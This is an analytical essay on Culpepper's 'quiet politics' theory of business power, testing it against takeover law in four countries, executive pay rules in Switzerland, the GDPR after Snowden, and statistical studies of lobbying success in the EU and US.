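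Culpepper's account of what followed, in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*, is the book's strongest evidence of business influence. The Liberal Party (VVD), which was in government from 1994 to 2006, wanted reform, and so did organisations of institutional investors. But a well-organised managerial lobby kept defeating their proposals. The reformers had money, expertise and cabinet seats, so the managers' success cannot simply reflect a lack of opposition.

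Still, some opponents did not try hard. IR Impact's *A prayer without an end* (2000) reports that some observers, including Peters, blamed shareholders for managers' continuing lack of accountability.

The main competing explanation is that managers won because labour was on their side. Evidence from Eurofound partly supports this. Unions and employers had both been fairly supportive of takeover defences, and works councils, which employees elect to represent them, had usually sided with management against bidders. In October 1997 a Dutch court stopped a takeover because those involved had not considered employees' interests.

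Culpepper calls the labour–management coalition a myth because labour played so little part in making the rules. Unions were not on the Peters Committee, and they complained that its report almost completely neglected workers. The next committee issued *The Dutch Corporate Governance Code*, which replaced the Peters Committee's forty recommendations in 2003. The list of bodies that requested the code includes employers, directors, pension funds, shareholders and the stock exchange, but no union.

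The two supposed partners, Dutch managers and unions, disagreed about how to choose supervisory board members. Unions had long wanted employees to appoint some of them, as in Germany, while employers generally preferred the existing system, which lasted through the 1990s. A 2004 reform then gave works councils a stronger right to recommend candidates for a third of the seats, which was less than unions had sought. This suggests that managers were the stronger partner, but it does not show that they could have kept their takeover defences if unions had joined the investors.

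### Japan: from friendly shareholders to courts

Japanese companies' protective shareholdings collapsed between 1996 and 2005. According to *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, Culpepper's chapter on the country, formal rules and courts then replaced informal relationships in determining who could take over a company. Bidders made more attempts but rarely succeeded.

The most famous attempt came in February 2005. Livedoor, an internet company run by the young entrepreneur Takafumi Horie, revealed that it had bought about 35% of Nippon Broadcasting System, a radio company with a large stake in Fuji Television. Nippon Broadcasting tried to give Fuji rights to buy new shares, which would have reduced Livedoor's stake to a small minority. Courts in Tokyo blocked the plan in March because its purpose was to keep the existing managers in control. The companies settled the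 following month.

In May the economy and justice ministries issued guidelines on takeover defences. A company could adopt a defence that protected corporate value, was disclosed in advance, respected the will of shareholders, and was necessary and reasonable. Japan also passed a new company law that year. *The Livedoor Looking Glass*, an article in the N.Y.U. Journal of Law and Business, traces the influence of the American state of Delaware on the guidelines, the company law and the court rulings. Delaware's courts let directors resist a bid but review their reasons.

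At a 2007 seminar in Tokyo, Culpepper argued that business executives, helped by government officials, had played a major role in framing Japan's takeover debate (The Japan Times, *Governance rules often spun by managers*, 2007). The timing of the guidelines partly supports this. Officials and business were already working on takeover defences when Livedoor's bid made the subject famous, and the economy ministry had set up its expert group months earlier, in September 2004.

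The officials may have had more influence than this account allows. From the late 1990s, younger officials in the economic ministries increasingly saw companies as a way to produce wealth, and less as communities with duties to society. They deregulated company finance and changed corporate governance rules. If they wanted companies to be open to some takeovers, guidelines that allowed defences but limited them were a compromise between managers and the state. Managers writing their own rules would probably have chosen fewer limits.

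### Testing the rival explanations

Party politics explains these outcomes poorly. French companies began to sell their friendly stakes under a conservative government and continued under a Socialist one. The Dutch Liberals spent twelve years in office without getting their reform. In Japan the Liberal Democratic Party led the government throughout the collapse of the old protection. In Germany the Social Democrats favoured more liberal corporate governance than the Christian Democrats, the reverse of the usual expectation. One reason is that shareholders and employees can both want to limit managers' control.

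Callaghan and Höpner used a statistical model to compare how well nationality and party group predicted how each member voted when the European Parliament tied on the directive. The small party groups mostly voted together, but the large centre-left and centre-right groups split along national lines. More than 90% of German members voted against the directive and more than 90% of British members voted for it. Party mattered for some members, but it cannot explain why German Social Democrats and Christian Democrats voted the same way.

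Callaghan and Höpner interpret this result as a "clash of capitalisms", in which politicians defend their own country's way of running companies. German managers wanted protection from takeovers, and the German economic model also relied on it. Both theories therefore predict the same votes, so the result does not establish Culpepper's explanation either.

*Political Determinants of Corporate Governance* (2003), by the Harvard Law School professor Mark Roe, offers a broader political theory. It argues that social democracies press managers to keep jobs and avoid profitable risks. Shareholders respond by keeping large blocks of shares so they can watch managers closely, and widely held companies remain rare. This may help explain why Germany and the United States developed such different patterns of ownership. It is less useful for explaining the changes described in *Quiet Politics and Business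 Power*, because France did not stop being a social democracy in the late 1990s, and Japan had protective shareholdings under decades of conservative rule.

Legal tradition is easier to reject as an explanation of the divergence. Rafael La Porta and colleagues argued in the late 1990s that countries with English common law protect outside shareholders better than those with civil law. All four of Culpepper's countries have civil law. La Porta and colleagues placed France and the Netherlands in the French civil law family and Germany and Japan in the German one, but in each family, one country's friendly shareholders or legal defences largely disappeared while the other's survived. Legal tradition may still affect shareholder protection over a century, but it did not change in the 1990s.

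The coalition explanation is the hardest to dismiss. Peter Gourevitch and James Shinn, among others, argue that takeover rules depend on the alliances between managers, workers and owners. If managers and workers ally, they block takeovers. On this theory, France changed because managers left their coalition with workers.

Culpepper and the coalition theorists therefore agree on much of what happened in France, but disagree about whether workers could have made a difference. French workers had as much to fear from takeovers after managers changed their minds as before, yet the protection disappeared. That counts in Culpepper's favour, although French employees also had less power inside companies than German ones. A better test would be a case where managers wanted an open market and strong unions fought to keep it closed, but none of the four countries provides one.

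Bankers and advisers may matter as much as managers. In *Contestants, Profiteers, and the Political Dynamics of Marketization* (2018), a study of shareholder rights in Britain, Germany and France since the late nineteenth century, Callaghan argues that "profiteers", who earn money from takeover contests whoever wins, use their earnings to lobby for more contests. Callaghan (2009) found that parties in all three countries had become more supportive of takeovers. A theory based only on what managers of large firms want has trouble explaining such a general trend, unless managers in all three countries also became more supportive.

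### Objections to the case method

The book won the 2012 Stein Rokkan Prize for comparative social science, and the review *Quiet politics* praised how carefully the book compared its explanation with competing ones. But the four cases leave some important questions unanswered.

The evidence that managers influenced the takeover rules, rather than merely agreeing with them, differs by country. It is strongest in the Netherlands, where managers defeated organised opponents in government. It is much weaker in Germany, because almost everyone with political power agreed with the managers. French managers plainly caused the sale of the friendly stakes, but they did it as shareholders. In Japan, officials shared control and may have had their own aims.

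Culpepper can reply that process-tracing may show a minister dropping a proposal after managers objected, which no count of wins could reveal. This is a good reply, but lobbyists may exaggerate their own importance in interviews, and ministers may not know what they would have done without the lobbying.

A related problem is that managers were partly passing on pressure from others if investors and ownership structures determined what they wanted. French managers may have embraced takeovers because foreign investors already owned much of their companies and demanded it. In 2001 foreign investors held only 14% of the shares in German listed companies, so German managers may have been freer to refuse. The structure of ownership mattered too, because an owner with 70% of a company's shares can reject a bid alone, and 70% was the median size of the blocks that German industrial firms held in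 other companies.

In a 2013 paper, Callaghan raises a different objection, about the choice of cases. Culpepper measured salience by counting news stories from 1997 to 2006 and suggested that voters ignored takeover rules because they were boring or complex. Callaghan thinks voters ignored them because takeovers were so rare. Even in France, bidders had attempted fewer than one contested takeover a year on average since 1990, and most of the companies involved were in finance, where no blue-collar jobs were at stake.

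Attention to takeovers can be traced over a longer period in Britain, where bids became common in the 1950s. In 1959 a Financial Times columnist wrote that takeovers were almost the "only issues on which the Socialists could win an election these days." General news coverage of takeover bids in The Times peaked that year and never returned to that level, even during the much larger takeover booms of later decades. Parliamentary debates on takeovers rose and fell with the number of bids, but also became rarer over time. From 1998 on, takeovers featured in less than one House of Commons debate a year on average.

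Callaghan explains this as a rise and fall in public attention. The first takeovers in a country attract attention because the rules are crude and scandals are common. As bids become routine, regulators gain experience, scandals become rarer and journalists lose interest. More people profit from takeovers, while workers whose companies already belong to investors who readily move their money have less left to defend. A takeover rule can therefore get little attention either because bids are almost unknown or because they are routine. France partly fits this pattern. Takeovers received little attention there until the mid-1980s, then provoked "passionate reactions", disappeared from the agenda and returned ten years later.

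This weakens Culpepper's account in one respect. If strong defences prevent bids, and voters stay uninterested because there are no bids, then managers' success helps cause the public inattention that Culpepper uses to explain it. Public attention also does not always decide the outcome. Many British voters disliked takeovers in the 1950s, as did the managers of target companies, but the City of London later wrote a takeover code that restricted managers' defences.

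Callaghan acknowledges that Culpepper's book was mainly about the consequences of low salience, not its causes. A study of quiet issues can show how managers win on them, but it can't by itself show that managers would do worse if the public started to care, because salience hardly varies among the cases. Culpepper therefore added a chapter on executive pay, which did attract public attention.

Not all of the takeover fights were quiet, however. Vodafone's bid for Mannesmann and Livedoor's bid for Nippon Broadcasting were both front-page news for weeks. A defender of the book could reply that public interest in a bid is different from interest in the rules. People followed Horie's challenge to the Japanese establishment as a story about personalities and television, but that does not mean they had views on how a company may issue rights to new shares, or that they would vote on the subject.

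The distinction is reasonable, but it needs evidence. Otherwise, whenever business won despite public attention, a researcher could say that the public was interested in the wrong thing. Polls that asked voters about takeover rules before and after each bid would help. Japan Spotlight (2006) describes a survey from early 2005 in which about 80% of employees at Japanese companies had no objection to mergers and acquisitions, even by foreign firms, if the deals increased the company's value. In another survey, 60% called such deals a normal part of today's world. These surveys did not measure how much people cared about the issue, but they do suggest that Japanese managers could not count on popular hostility to takeovers when they asked for new defences.

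In Germany, by contrast, more public attention may have helped managers. Politicians and unions had sided with Mannesmann against Vodafone, and few German voters were likely to punish a legislator for protecting German companies from foreign buyers. The 2001 takeover law is therefore a poor test of whether public attention weakens business, however much attention the law received.

### What happened after the book

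Later rule changes help test Culpepper's argument, because he could not have chosen his cases to fit them. The first came in France, where the issue initially drew a great deal of public attention. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal planned to shut its blast furnaces at Florange in the north-east, and François Hollande promised action there during the 2012 presidential campaign. The resulting 2014 law required large companies to look for a buyer before closing a site. It also gave double votes to shareholders who had held registered shares for at least two years, unless the company opted out, and let boards resist bids without asking shareholders first.

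Culpepper's argument correctly implies that politicians will take control of an issue once voters care about it. Managers disliked having to look for buyers, but the law also gave them more ways to resist a takeover. Some companies asked their shareholders to keep the old voting rules anyway. An electoral campaign about saving jobs had thus strengthened managers against bidders without their organisations having to lobby quietly for it.

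In 2021, Dutch boards gained the right to invoke a reflection period of up to 250 days when they faced a hostile bid or an attempt by shareholders to replace directors. The proposal followed two highly publicised bids in 2017, by Kraft Heinz for Unilever and by the American paint company PPG for AkzoNobel. Employers wanted protection and institutional investors opposed it, much as in the 1990s. Managers won again, but this time after a public debate in which many politicians worried about losing Dutch companies to foreign owners, so their success does not show that they could have won if the public had opposed them.

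These two laws also count against the idea that takeover rules move steadily in favour of shareholders and the advisers who profit from bids, because both moved the rules in the other direction.

Japan moved in the opposite direction in 2023, when the economy ministry issued new guidelines telling boards to give sincere consideration to any serious takeover offer. *Designing a New Framework to Regulate Hostile Takeovers in a Changing Japan* (2025) links the revised guidelines to a broader effort to revive growth, and describes a burst of hostile bids since 2021 and a more welcoming attitude towards them. Few voters follow ministry guidelines on acquisitions. If most Japanese managers opposed the change, then business lost while politics was quiet, most likely because officials had their own expertise.

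But some large Japanese companies had begun to make unsolicited bids themselves, and their managers may have wanted easier takeovers for the same reason as French managers in the 1990s. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to know what managers' organisations asked for *before* the ministry decided. If the researcher inferred their wishes from the final guidelines, managers would count as winners whatever the ministry decided.

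## Issues that moved from quiet to noisy

Culpepper also studied executive pay, to see what happens when voters do care. The same managers have a stake in it and again know more than the legislators who write the rules, but voters have opinions about what bosses earn.

In the book's chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper notes that politicians would win few votes by fighting managers over corporate control. They can win more by fighting over pay. Comparing the two issues doesn't isolate the effect of public attention, though, because pay is also much simpler than takeover law. Legislators can see that 10 million francs is a lot of money without an expert's help, so managers' expertise might count for less even if the public paid no attention.

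### What governments enacted, and what happened to pay

In 2002 the British Parliament required listed companies to let shareholders vote on top executives' pay. The companies had to hold the vote but could ignore the result. The United States, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden later passed similar laws, according to Thomas and Van der Elst, in *Say on Pay Around the World*. France went further, and executives there can lose their variable pay if shareholders reject the amounts, but shareholders rarely reject them, according to Bonstow and Bucelli (2026), in *A Look at France's Approach to Executive Remuneration Voting*.

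Managers therefore lost the argument over whether to have a rule, but most of the rules were mild. Bad publicity also seems to have done little to reduce pay directly. *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* examined press coverage of chief executives' pay from 1992 to 2008. After more negative coverage, companies granted fewer stock options, the form of pay the press criticised most, but they raised salaries and other less contentious pay, and total pay did not change.

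*Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggests that many readers enjoy stories about executive pay as entertainment. Coverage of Dennis Kozlowski, who ran the conglomerate Tyco, repeatedly mentioned a $6,000 shower curtain. Researchers who measure public attention by counting news articles include such stories even if no reader wants a new law.

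### The Swiss vote against "fat-cat" salaries

Swiss business traditionally preferred to settle matters in private. In 1963 the director of the main business federation, now called Economiesuisse, wrote that it had more influence "when we stay discreetly in the background". *From Quiet to Noisy Politics* (Mach, David and colleagues, 2021) shows that this approach still worked on the issue of executive pay in the 1990s. Parliament passed a stricter stock exchange law in 1996, but the stock exchange then wrote very lax rules on disclosing what top managers earned.

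In 2001 Swissair, the national airline, collapsed, and the media revealed that Swiss managers had received very high pay even when they had plainly failed. Economiesuisse responded with a voluntary code. Members of parliament from both left and right wanted stricter rules, and the government proposed a reform of company law. Thomas Minder, who ran a small company and belonged to no party, thought the proposal too weak. In October 2006 he launched a popular initiative, a procedure in which 100,000 signatures force a national vote on changing the constitution.

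Minder wanted shareholders to hold binding votes on the pay of directors and top managers, and to re-elect board members every year. His initiative would also ban "golden parachutes" for departing executives and set criminal penalties for anyone who broke the rules. Bernhard and Hirter (2025) report in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics, that the tabloid *Blick* promoted the initiative heavily but hardly any politicians supported it at first.

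Minder submitted about 114,000 valid signatures for his initiative in February 2008. Parliament argued about it for years, then agreed in 2012 on a milder law that would take effect if voters rejected the initiative. The law included much of what Minder wanted, so managers would lose their voluntary code whichever side won the vote.

Economiesuisse led a well-funded but troubled campaign against the initiative, with support from the other main business associations and the national parties of the centre and right. In early 2013 the public learned that a PR agency working for Economiesuisse had hired students to post comments online under false names. The federation also commissioned a short disaster film, *Grounding 2026*, but found it too dramatic to release. Then, on 15 February, news broke that Daniel Vasella, the departing chairman of the drug company Novartis, was due to receive 72 million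 francs. He gave up the money within days, but the outrage helped Minder.

On 3 March 2013, 67.9% of voters approved the initiative, with majorities in every canton. It was Economiesuisse's worst defeat in a popular vote, and its president and director soon resigned. A survey after the vote found that 72% of sympathisers of the right-wing Swiss People's Party had voted yes, although the national party recommended a no. Eleven of the party's cantonal branches had also refused to follow that recommendation. Mach and colleagues connect this to Culpepper's observation that parties of the right "will throw their business allies under the bus" once supporting them becomes too politically damaging.

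Business won back some of what it had lost when attention faded. The government had a year to turn the amendment into detailed rules, and it changed several points of its draft after receiving many submissions (Swiss Federal Office of Justice, *Initiative Against Fat-Cat Salaries becomes law*, 2013). Minder's committee complained that the final version had mild penalties and still allowed signing bonuses and consultancy contracts for executives. Mach and colleagues conclude that business associations partly offset their defeat at this stage. Hacker and Pierson would expect this, but it also follows from Culpepper's argument, since few voters follow the drafting of an ordinance.

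Chief executives' pay at the largest companies fell, then rose again. tvsvizzera.it's *Executive pay comes into line as laws kick in* reports that the average at the 20 largest companies dropped from 8.2 million francs in 2014 to 7.2 million soon afterwards. By 2024 it was back up to 8.3 million, according to *Remuneration of Swiss CEOs of listed companies rises again* (2025), a study by Ethos, a foundation that represents pension funds. At the smallest listed companies, average pay rose by 30% over the decade. Median pay, which is less sensitive to a few very large pay packages, is more favourable to the initiative. At the 100 largest companies it fell from 2.4 million francs in 2013 to 2.2 million in 2023, according to The Swiss Times' *Swipra sees shareholder rights strengthened on the "Minder" anniversary* (2024). More recently, however, managers' pay has risen by 29% in five years, according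 to TicinoNews' *Ethos* (2026).

These figures can't rule out that pay would have risen much faster without the initiative. Most people who voted yes did so because they thought managers earned too much, but the initiative gave the decision on pay to shareholders. At the largest companies' 2025 meetings, shareholders approved the pay reports with 89% of votes on average.

Later in 2013 the Swiss voted on a proposal to limit pay directly by capping executives' earnings at 12 times those of a company's lowest-paid employee. They rejected it by about two to one after a campaign by big business, The Independent reported in *Swiss voters reject '1:12' proposal to cap top executives' pay*. Executive pay was a prominent issue all year, so a change in attention can hardly explain why business lost in March and won a few months later. The proposals were different, and voters liked the March one much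 more.

### Data protection before and after Snowden

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to an experiment, because public attention jumped while the same legislature was working on the same bill. The European Commission's proposal of January 2012 would have required companies to get people's explicit consent to collect their data, and would have let regulators fine companies up to 2% of their worldwide income.

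Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes the next 17 months as quiet politics. Technology companies hired people with inside knowledge of Brussels, and a former member of the European Parliament led Facebook's team. By May 2013 Parliament's lead committee had received more than 3,000 amendments. Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, feared that Parliament would weaken existing law. On 6 June the commissioner responsible, Viviane Reding, could only promise not to go below the level of protection Europeans had enjoyed since 1995.

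Within a day, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor. The documents described how the agency obtained data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage tripled. That autumn the committee approved a version stronger than the Commission's proposal by 48 votes to one. Albrecht said the members took only two hours to agree on amendments he had not expected them to accept. The full Parliament backed the bill in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour and hardly any against.

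In *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) found that high public attention weakened foreign companies in particular. EU institutions worry about their legitimacy when the public is watching, and campaigners can point to foreign firms' money and connections as a reason to distrust them. Resources that help an American company on a quiet issue can therefore hurt it once the issue becomes noisy. An earlier version of the paper, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, used leaked position papers from business groups to study five key parts of the GDPR, and the results strongly supported this prediction. European companies suffered too because, as Kalyanpur and Newman explain in *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, people had come to see them as allies, or even tools, of the American ones.

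This case is some of the best evidence for Culpepper's claim, because Snowden did not leak the documents in response to how companies were doing in the European Parliament. But the leaks changed what people thought as well as how much attention they paid. Before June 2013 the US government had helped the companies lobby, and afterwards that help was an embarrassment. If newspapers had spent the summer covering small firms that struggled with privacy paperwork instead, coverage might also have tripled, but the companies might have won.

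Business had not clearly won during the quiet period, either. The Commission wrote a strict proposal when few people were paying attention, and Parliament's lead committee had not yet voted. Rossi's evidence that companies were winning comes from the amendments, the opinions of other parliamentary committees and the alarm of people like Albrecht. Snowden's disclosures may have saved a bill that officials had already written against the wishes of business.

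### Loud politics with quiet bargains inside it

In 2021 the journal *Politics & Society* published a special issue on whether quiet politics survives when politics in general becomes louder. It included the Swiss study and research on Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Hungary.

Britain's membership of the European Union changed from a minor concern to the main issue in national politics. Morgan and Ibsen report that in March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Before the 2016 referendum, many of the largest companies supported staying in the EU and warned that leaving would damage the economy. Opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear", and voters chose to leave. Business associations and some ministers then argued that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed technical work away from constant publicity, but they could not make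 the issue quiet again.

Business was not united, however. JCB and Dyson, manufacturers that sold mainly outside the EU, supported leaving, as did some hedge fund managers. Many other companies stayed silent because they were afraid of offending customers or politicians. In the 1975 referendum on membership, business had almost unanimously wanted to stay, and Britain stayed. The defeat of business over Brexit might therefore owe as much to its divisions as to public attention. The two causes are hard to separate because the divisions got worse as Brexit became noisier, according to Magnus Feldmann and Glenn Morgan's study in the special issue.

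In Denmark, attention hurt unions as well as employers. Exporters and their allied unions negotiated deals, and union members rejected some of them after the media and rival unionists publicised who would lose. Culpepper notes that noisy campaigns could push the metalworkers' union to leave its alliance with employers and side with other unions.

In Hungary and Ireland, noisy politics left some arrangements with foreign companies in place. Hungary's government campaigned on nationalism but kept its arrangements with German carmakers. Ireland cut spending severely after the financial crisis but kept the low corporate taxes that attracted American technology companies, and those companies gained influence. Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan, who studied both countries, point out that Irish owners had kept control of local banks, shops and utilities and also benefited from foreign investment, so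 the crisis did not turn the country against multinationals.

Both cases fit Culpepper's claim if researchers measure attention to the particular rule. An election about austerity can be noisy while corporate tax stays quiet. But as with Hungary's carmakers, structural power might have protected the Irish bargain even if voters had noticed it.

### Does salience belong to the issue?

Morgan and Ibsen conclude from the special issue that salience is "socially constructed", so no subject is quiet or noisy by nature. Businesses try to keep some subjects off the agenda, and the people a deal excludes try to put them on it. Scandals and crises can help the excluded people. On this view, takeover law was quiet partly because powerful people kept it quiet.

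Culpepper replied in a footnote that this is often true and that salience varies with the political context. But he argued that voters in most places care about certain subjects anyway, including immigration, trade, executive pay and income tax.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Morgan and Ibsen accept that technical subjects are less likely to become noisy, and that finance could always have become noisy because it affects so many people. Culpepper accepts that attention to any subject rises and falls. They disagree about how much of that rise and fall campaigners and businesses can control.

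The Swiss pay case supports a position between them. Executive pay is on Culpepper's list of typically noisy issues, yet in the 1990s a stock exchange could write lax rules on it without much trouble. It took a bankrupt airline, media rankings of top earners and a stubborn businessman, Minder, to bring the issue to a national vote. But the subject also helped Minder, because most people have some idea of what a fair wage is. He probably could not have collected 114,000 signatures about the transferability of registered shares.

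How to test whether public attention limits business power depends on where salience comes from. If it comes mostly from the issue itself, comparing quiet and noisy issues also means comparing different kinds of issue, such as share registers and salaries. If people construct it, business is already exercising influence when it keeps a subject quiet, and researchers who treat attention as an outside force will miss that influence.

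### Attention may follow a defeat already under way

Campaigners have limited time and money, so they tend to publicise issues on which they expect the public to agree with them. Reporters like to cover conflict, and there is none over a policy that business controls completely until legislators begin to stop siding with business. Public attention would then accompany business defeats even if it did nothing to cause them.

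The Swiss case shows signs of this. The Local's *Minder 'hit a nerve'* (2013) reported that Economiesuisse's director said after the vote that 80% of people had supported the initiative at the start. He had an interest in making the defeat look inevitable, but if the figure is roughly right, support fell by about 12 percentage points during the noisiest part of the campaign. In that case, business was losing before most of the noise began, and its campaign may have won some voters back.

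Attention may still have mattered. Opinion polls alone had not changed the law, and the 80% had no way to outvote Economiesuisse until Minder forced a referendum. Publicity also seems to have come before some of the political losses. The revelations about pay followed Swissair's collapse in 2001, then members of parliament demanded stricter rules, and the parties' loyalty to business weakened further during the campaign. But Swiss business had been dividing since the 1990s for other reasons, including the arrival of foreign managers and disputes between exporters and domestic firms. A more united business community might have stopped the initiative despite the publicity, or agreed on a stricter code early enough that Minder never launched it.

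## Statistical studies of lobbying success

Studying many issues on which business agreed can separate the effects of public attention from those of divisions within business. Mark Smith, an American political scientist, did this for US lawmaking since the Second World War. His *American Business and Political Power* (2000) concludes that even a united business community loses legislative battles unless the public supports it.

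Smith followed the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include small and large companies in many industries. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) explains that the Chamber can take a strong position only if it won't alienate much of its membership. That limits it to subjects that affect nearly every employer, such as health-care costs and workplace safety. But these subjects also mobilize unions, consumer groups and environmentalists. The issues that unite business also get the most media coverage, so voters learn enough to hold legislators to account.

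Graham Wilson (2001) wrote in a review of Smith's book that business is more likely to win when it is less united. Broad issues tend to unite business and also provoke strong opposition, so unity and defeat occur together even if neither causes the other. A tax break for one industry, by contrast, may leave most other companies and most voters indifferent.

These results support Culpepper's claim, since they show that business can lose on prominent issues even when it is united. Smith also worried that business faces no serious opposition on many technical issues that together matter a great deal.

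Smith found no evidence that policy moves towards business in bad economic times, when governments should be most afraid of losing investment. This is only weak evidence against structural power. Graham Wilson thinks it is risky to rely on a statistical model that shows no relationship between public opinion and pro-business policy, because both are so hard to measure. Governments that always fear losing investment might also favour business just as much in good years, which this test would not detect.

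Smith argues that companies shifted public opinion somewhat in their favour by giving more money to sympathetic think tanks from the 1970s onwards. If so, this funding may have contributed to some of the victories that business won with public support. But Smith acknowledges that the trends in think tanks' media appearances and in public opinion could have coincided for other reasons.

In *With a Little Help from the People* (2018), Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher studied 50 issues from opinion surveys in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, using news coverage to identify what advocates wanted. They found that public support affects whether advocates get their way. Supporting Culpepper's claim would require more specific evidence that public opinion constrains business more as voters pay more attention.

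### Turning positions into scores

Many laws end in compromise, so a simple count of wins and losses misses how much each side got. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) instead placed positions and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose 70 European Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and interviewed the Commission officials who had worked on them. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and said where 1,043 advocates stood, 651 of which were companies or business associations. They also placed on the scale the final policy and the reversion point, which is the policy that would have applied without a new law.

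An advocate's score on an issue is

success = |*x* − *RP*| − |*x* − *O*|

where *x* is what the advocate wanted, *RP* is the reversion point and *O* is the outcome. A positive score means that the law brought policy closer to what the advocate wanted.

One of the issues was how quiet car tyres should be. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits, which were also the reversion point, so both groups are at 0 on the scale. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, which is 100. The final limits were between 70 and 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official interviewed placed this outcome at about 75 on the scale. Motoring associations were somewhere in between, and their position of 50 in the table is an assumption.

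| | Wanted (*x*) | Distance from reversion point | Distance from outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 0 | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Motoring associations | 50 | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| Environmental groups | 100 | 100 | 25 | +75 |

These scores measure whether advocates gained or lost, but not whether their lobbying changed the outcome. If the EU's institutions would have chosen 75 even without any lobbying, the environmental groups would still score +75, although they changed nothing. If the outcome would have been 95 without the manufacturers' lobbying, the manufacturers moved the policy 20 points in their favour but still score −75.

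Dür and colleagues accept that their scores could reflect luck, but argue that luck alone would not consistently favour one type of group. It could consistently favour citizen groups, though, if officials happen to want the same things as they do. By Dür and colleagues' own account, the Commission likes proposing regulation because new laws expand its powers, and citizen groups usually want more regulation.

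### When business loses in the European Union

Citizen groups gained 25 points on average, while business advocates lost 2. If gains and losses of five points or less count as draws, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost. Among business advocates, 39% won and 44% lost.

Part of the gap comes from what each side wanted. About 36% of business advocates wanted exactly the reversion point, so the best score they could get was 0. The overall result held when Dür and colleagues left these advocates out. But the final policy was typically closer to what business wanted than to what citizen groups wanted, so a measure based only on that distance would make business look more successful. A later book by the same three political scientists, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, reaches the more moderate conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

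Business did worse when interest groups disagreed more. It gained almost 10 points on issues with little conflict and lost almost 9 on issues with a lot. Citizen groups' average rose from 16 to 28. The measure itself produces some of this pattern, because when every group wants the same policy, they all get the same score. But that doesn't explain why business went from gaining to losing.

This is good evidence that opponents matter, but conflict between organised groups is different from public attention. Lobbyists can fight hard over tyre noise while voters ignore the subject. In this sample, proposals with more news coverage tended to have slightly less conflict (a correlation of −0.20).

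News coverage had no clear relationship with success. This does not refute Culpepper's claim, because the test measured the effect of coverage on advocates in general. If heavy coverage raised citizen groups' scores by 10 points and lowered those of an equal number of business advocates by 10, the average effect would be zero even though coverage hurt business, as Culpepper argues. Testing his claim requires estimating the effect of coverage on business separately, as Dür and colleagues did for conflict.

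Business gained about 24 points on average where the European Parliament was only consulted, but lost 3 where Parliament shared the power to make law. This supports Culpepper's expectation that managers do better when they deal mainly with officials than when elected politicians decide.

Business did no better relative to citizen groups when it was united. It trailed them by about 29 points on issues where business mostly agreed and by about 21 points where it was more divided. The estimates are too uncertain to show that unity hurt business, but they fit Smith's finding that a united business community often loses.

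### Money and the status quo

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to study the issues lobbyists normally work on, instead of the famous cases. They used official lobbying reports to choose organisations at random, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to how Medicare paid social workers in nursing homes. The researchers grouped advocates who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides" and followed each issue for four years.

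The side with more money did not reliably win. The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Money can still help. Wealthy lobbies attract wealthy opponents and often work alongside poorer groups that want the same result. Only 19 issues had a very lopsided balance of resources. In one statistical model, moving a side from the 20th to the 80th percentile of strength relative to its opponents raised its chance of at least some success within two years from 17% to 32% if it wanted change, and from 76% to 94% if it was defending existing policy. Both effects faded over four years.

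As those figures suggest, defending a policy was much easier than changing it. After four years, policy had not changed at all on 58 of the 98 issues. Many proposals failed because nobody in power had time for them. But when the president's administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that defenders would keep the existing policy for two years fell from 88% to 29%.

The status quo advantage also makes business power hard to measure, because existing rules reflect past lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. Banks charged fees on loans that the government guaranteed, so they earned money at little risk. If Congress rejected a proposal to give the banks more, a count of recent lobbying outcomes would include this as a defeat, although the banks would keep everything they had won before.

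This may help explain why other studies find more influence. Martin Gilens found that the positions of leading interest groups help predict policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both findings can be true because a few well-established groups shape policy, while the total resources on opposing sides cancel out.

How often business wins also depends on who opposes it. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed unions, but only nine of 16 others on which it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small, but Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) also reports low success for most unions under two other measures, one based on groups' stated positions and one on the judgement of policy historians.

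### Does attention make policy change more likely?

Baumgartner and colleagues measured salience by combining newspaper stories, television news segments, speeches in Congress and other activity. Most issues got very little attention. Only eight had more than 100 newspaper articles, and one of those, health coverage for the uninsured, had over 2,000.

| Attention | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
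|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| High | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Very high | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Policy changed more often on issues with more attention, but a pattern this strong would appear about 15% of the time if attention made no difference. Reporters may also cover an issue because they expect policy to change. Three of the four changes in the bottom row were major presidential initiatives, which would have attracted coverage anyway.

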